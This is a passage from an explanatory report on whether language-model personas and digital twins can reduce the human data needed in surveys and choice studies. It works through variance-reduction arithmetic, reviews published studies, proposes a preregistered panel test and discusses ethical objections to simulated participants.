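The best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N), which approaches ρ² as the number of simulated answers grows. A correlation of 0.36 therefore cuts the variance by at most 13%. However many personas the researcher adds, 200 people give no more precision than about 230 people (200 ÷ 0.87) would without personas.

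| Correlation | What 200 people are worth | People needed to match 200 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 202 | 198 |
| 0.36 | 230 | 174 |
| 0.50 | 267 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 392 | 102 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 | 38 |

A model needs a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of people needed. In the life-story experiment, a model as consistent as GPT-5.4 could reach at most 0.64, even with access to every respondent's preference.

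The figure of 0.36 is GPT-5.4's correlation with people's choices between those life stories. The prompt described every respondent simply as an adult American, so the correlation came entirely from some lives being more popular than others. But if the researcher asks all her nurses a single question, a model that knows nothing about them individually will have a correlation of about zero with their answers, so it won't reduce the amount of human data she needs.

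### How much researchers have saved so far

Jessica Hullman writes in *Validating language models as study participants* that adding simulated answers to human ones has increased the effective sample size by no more than about 15% in existing demonstrations, even when there were far more simulated answers than human ones. In the first of the two studies behind that figure, described by Hullman and colleagues, Broska and others combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%.

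The second is *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* by Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025). They used an American diet survey and two questions from a Pew panel, one about respondents' standard of living compared with their parents' and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated answers in four ways with small or inexpensive models, then corrected the results with 100 human answers. Without the correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With the correction and the best weight, the error fell to 3–5%.

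The gains in precision were much smaller. The four methods increased the value of the human answers by 1% to 7% on average. The best single result, 14%, came from the diet survey, where the model predicted what people ate on one day from what they ate on another. A nurse's earlier decisions are unlikely to predict as well whether she will leave her profession. With full weight on the model, every method made the estimates less precise than the 100 human answers alone.

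Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of human answers. Using most of them to correct the estimate worked far better than using them all to fine-tune the model. But this corrects only the estimate, and each simulated answer remains as wrong as before. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a researcher should therefore use the same method to correct the inferred weights on pay and free time, and should not treat the personas' individual choices as corrected.

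*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested digital twins on 12 classic experiments. The twins were built from the same 500-question dataset as Peng and colleagues' mega-study. Although each twin contained a good deal of information about one person, the twins barely predicted who would answer above or below the average for their own experimental group, with a median correlation of 0.03 across the experiments.

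In one experiment, two groups read the same facts in different words. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins appeared to replicate the average effect well. But their answers had a correlation of only 0.003 with those of individual people, which is too low to reduce the number of people needed. In another experiment, the twins' effect went in the wrong direction, yet their correlation with individuals was 0.26, the highest of the 12 experiments. Even at that correlation, adding twins to a study of 200 people would make its estimate only about as precise as one from 214 people.

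Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. This requires a correlation of at least √0.1, or about 0.32. In 500 random trials of each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up the shortfall.

The twins' 500 answers might have had little to do with the experiments, so the team added a survey in which American Democrats and Republicans guessed how hostile the other party was. Knowing someone's party should help predict those guesses. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, achieved only when the researchers calculated the weight from the full human sample. When they estimated the weight from a small sample, as anyone trying to use less human data would have to, using the model often made the results less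 precise.

These tests cover a few kinds of twin and mostly concern laboratory tasks, and people's own inconsistency accounts for part of the shortfall.

### Training a predictor on simulated choices

Simulated people look more useful when the aim is to predict choices. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, studied a game in which a computer-controlled travel agent has seven reviews of a hotel and shows the player one. The player scores a point by going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and each game lasts ten rounds. There are six agents with different strategies, including one that always shows the best review and one that is honest about bad hotels.

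The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the decisions of 100 people who were not in its training data. It was right just under 78% of the time when trained on data from 110 other people, and 79.1% of the time when trained only on 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B. Training on a mixture of human and simulated players raised this to 79.5%. In a different persuasion game, a predictor trained on 1,024 simulated games also beat one trained on 72 games with human players.

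This saving depended on the simulator. With players simulated by Llama-3-8B, accuracy stayed at about 72% whether there were 64 or 4,096 of them. Simulated players were most useful when they responded to the agent's past honesty as people did. Matching people's responses to the tone of a review did not help. The researchers could tell the good simulator from the bad one only because they had 100 real players to test against.

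The predictors trained only on simulated players were also badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often people made each choice. IRL infers preferences from those probabilities. If 70% of nurses would stay and a predictor predicts 90%, the softmax rule gives a preference for staying of 2.2 units of noise instead of 0.85. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data from the 110 people and used it to simulate new players, which raised accuracy to 80.1%. Adding the same human data to the predictor's training set left accuracy unchanged but nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.15 to 0.08.

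*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a larger reduction in the real data required, 53% to 69%, from a fine-tuning method called Distribution Shift Alignment, which teaches a model how answers shift between subgroups. That figure is not comparable with the gains from prediction-powered inference, which measure the precision of an estimate after human answers have removed its bias.

All these savings involve choices that many people had already made. People played the hotel game on a phone, and the 210 who finished it made 71,579 decisions. A researcher studying decisions to leave nursing has no comparable data for fine-tuning a simulator or finding out which simulator to trust.

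### Why a correction may fail on rare choices

A correction learned from common choices can fail when applied to rare ones. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of nurses would accept a transfer to another ward, but 40% do. The correction is to subtract 20 percentage points. If the same model predicts that 10% would give up work to care for a parent, the corrected figure is −10%, which is impossible.

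Making the correction in log-odds prevents impossible answers, but the result can still be wrong. The correction turns the 10% into about 5%. If the model exaggerates how much nurses want change but underestimates their sense of duty to their parents, the true figure might be 15%. The correction would then have made the prediction worse, and no one could tell from the data on ward transfers.

A correction can fail even when only the population changes. Wang and colleagues used models' errors on an original survey of Democrats and Republicans to correct the models' predictions for a second sample of Americans. With 500 human answers, the corrected predictions of five models came within about 3 to 7 points of the original survey's results, on average. Llama 4 Scout's predictions stayed about 29 points away, and increasing the number of human answers from 25 to 500 hardly helped. Nobody had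 asked the second sample these questions, so even the close matches don't prove that the corrections worked there.

The alternative is to collect human answers about the rare choice itself, which is difficult because few people make it. That rarity is also what makes simulation attractive. If 1% of nurses retrain as teachers each year, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average, and 13% of such samples will contain none. A researcher can reach more of them by recruiting more nurses who have looked into teaching. As long as she knows each nurse's chance of selection, she can weight the answers to represent the whole profession. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that works this way, called design-based supervised learning, which is related to prediction-powered inference.

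### A test using an existing panel

Panel surveys are a practical way to test simulated people on life choices because they question the same people regularly. Krsteski and colleagues used earlier waves of a panel to predict later answers that already existed. Predicting choices that people have not yet made would be a stronger test.

The order of the steps matters. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to estimate, document how they produce the predictions, generate them, and only then collect human answers from a separate sample. For life choices, this might work as follows:

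1. After one wave of the survey, the researchers identify members who may soon face a major decision, such as nurses under 40 or people whose parents have recently fallen ill.
2. They build a persona for each member from the existing records and have the model give a probability for every option, such as staying, changing employer, retraining or leaving work.
3. They publicly register the predictions, the prompts and the method of scoring before the next wave begins.
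4. At the next wave, the survey asks these members which options they had, which they turned down, and what they chose. It also puts a few of the model's hypothetical questions to a random subset.
5. The researchers compare the model with simple alternatives, such as a regression on the same records or the most common choice among similar people.

This order would rule out memorisation, and the questions about rejected options would provide information missing from employment records. The hypothetical questions would make it possible to measure separately how well the model predicts what people say and what they do.

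A panel of 20,000 adults in which 1% make a particular change each year would provide about 200 cases a year. To measure a correlation, researchers would also need people who considered the change and decided against it. With 400 people in total, the typical error in a correlation is about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a model that could replace a tenth of the sample from one that could replace almost nobody. The first useful results would arrive within a year or two. Learning whether people were glad of their choices would take much longer and require repeated surveys of the panel.

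Wang and colleagues point out that any human answers researchers use to choose a model or refine a prompt count towards the total human data required. A project that tunes its personas on answers from 500 people therefore still needs those 500 people. Researchers must also make sure that survey respondents are human, since AI agents can now complete online questionnaires and pass common attention checks.

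### What people lose when a model answers for them

Some objections would remain even if a model predicted people perfectly. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, including three commercial products. The promised benefits included greater speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six).

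Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome many practical faults, such as invented facts and poor imitations of minority views. Their deeper objection is that simulation shifts power to the researchers. Real participants can refuse a question, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper, and simulated ones do none of this. Agnew and colleagues are especially troubled by projects that simulate marginalised groups to make up for having excluded them.

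They also argue that researchers understand answers partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. In their example, an alien appears in a laboratory and nudges the mouse, which registers a preference for one of two website designs. The computer records a valid answer, but nobody has reason to think the alien prefers anything. On this view, a persona's choice of the distant job likewise gives no reason to think the persona prefers it, however often its choices match those of real nurses.

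The case for simulation is strongest where taking part would hurt someone. Aher and colleagues, whose work is among the 16 proposals, gave the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person. Agnew and colleagues concede that the practical faults of today's models do not defeat this argument. Shapira and colleagues add that simulated players reduce the need to collect private data. Moreover, ordinary surveys give people little power. A nurse who ticks a box about pay and distance has no say in what happens to her answer. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise research that counts people's presence as participation without giving them any influence.

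A real nurse can object to the question. Asked to choose between higher pay and living near her parents, she might reply that the trouble is night shifts, and that she could do either job if the hospital changed the rota. A persona usually picks one of the two options. If the researchers had never thought of night shifts, the reward function they inferred would omit that factor. They could therefore spend some of the effort that simulation saves on asking nurses which questions to put to the personas.

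Consent also matters when the simulation copies a particular person. A panel member who agreed to answer questions about her work once a year has not obviously agreed to let a model answer thousands more about her marriage or her father's care. Researchers could ask her permission before building the persona and let her withdraw it later. Agnew and colleagues make a similar recommendation for whole communities, whose members may be willing to give up their part in research but should be asked first.
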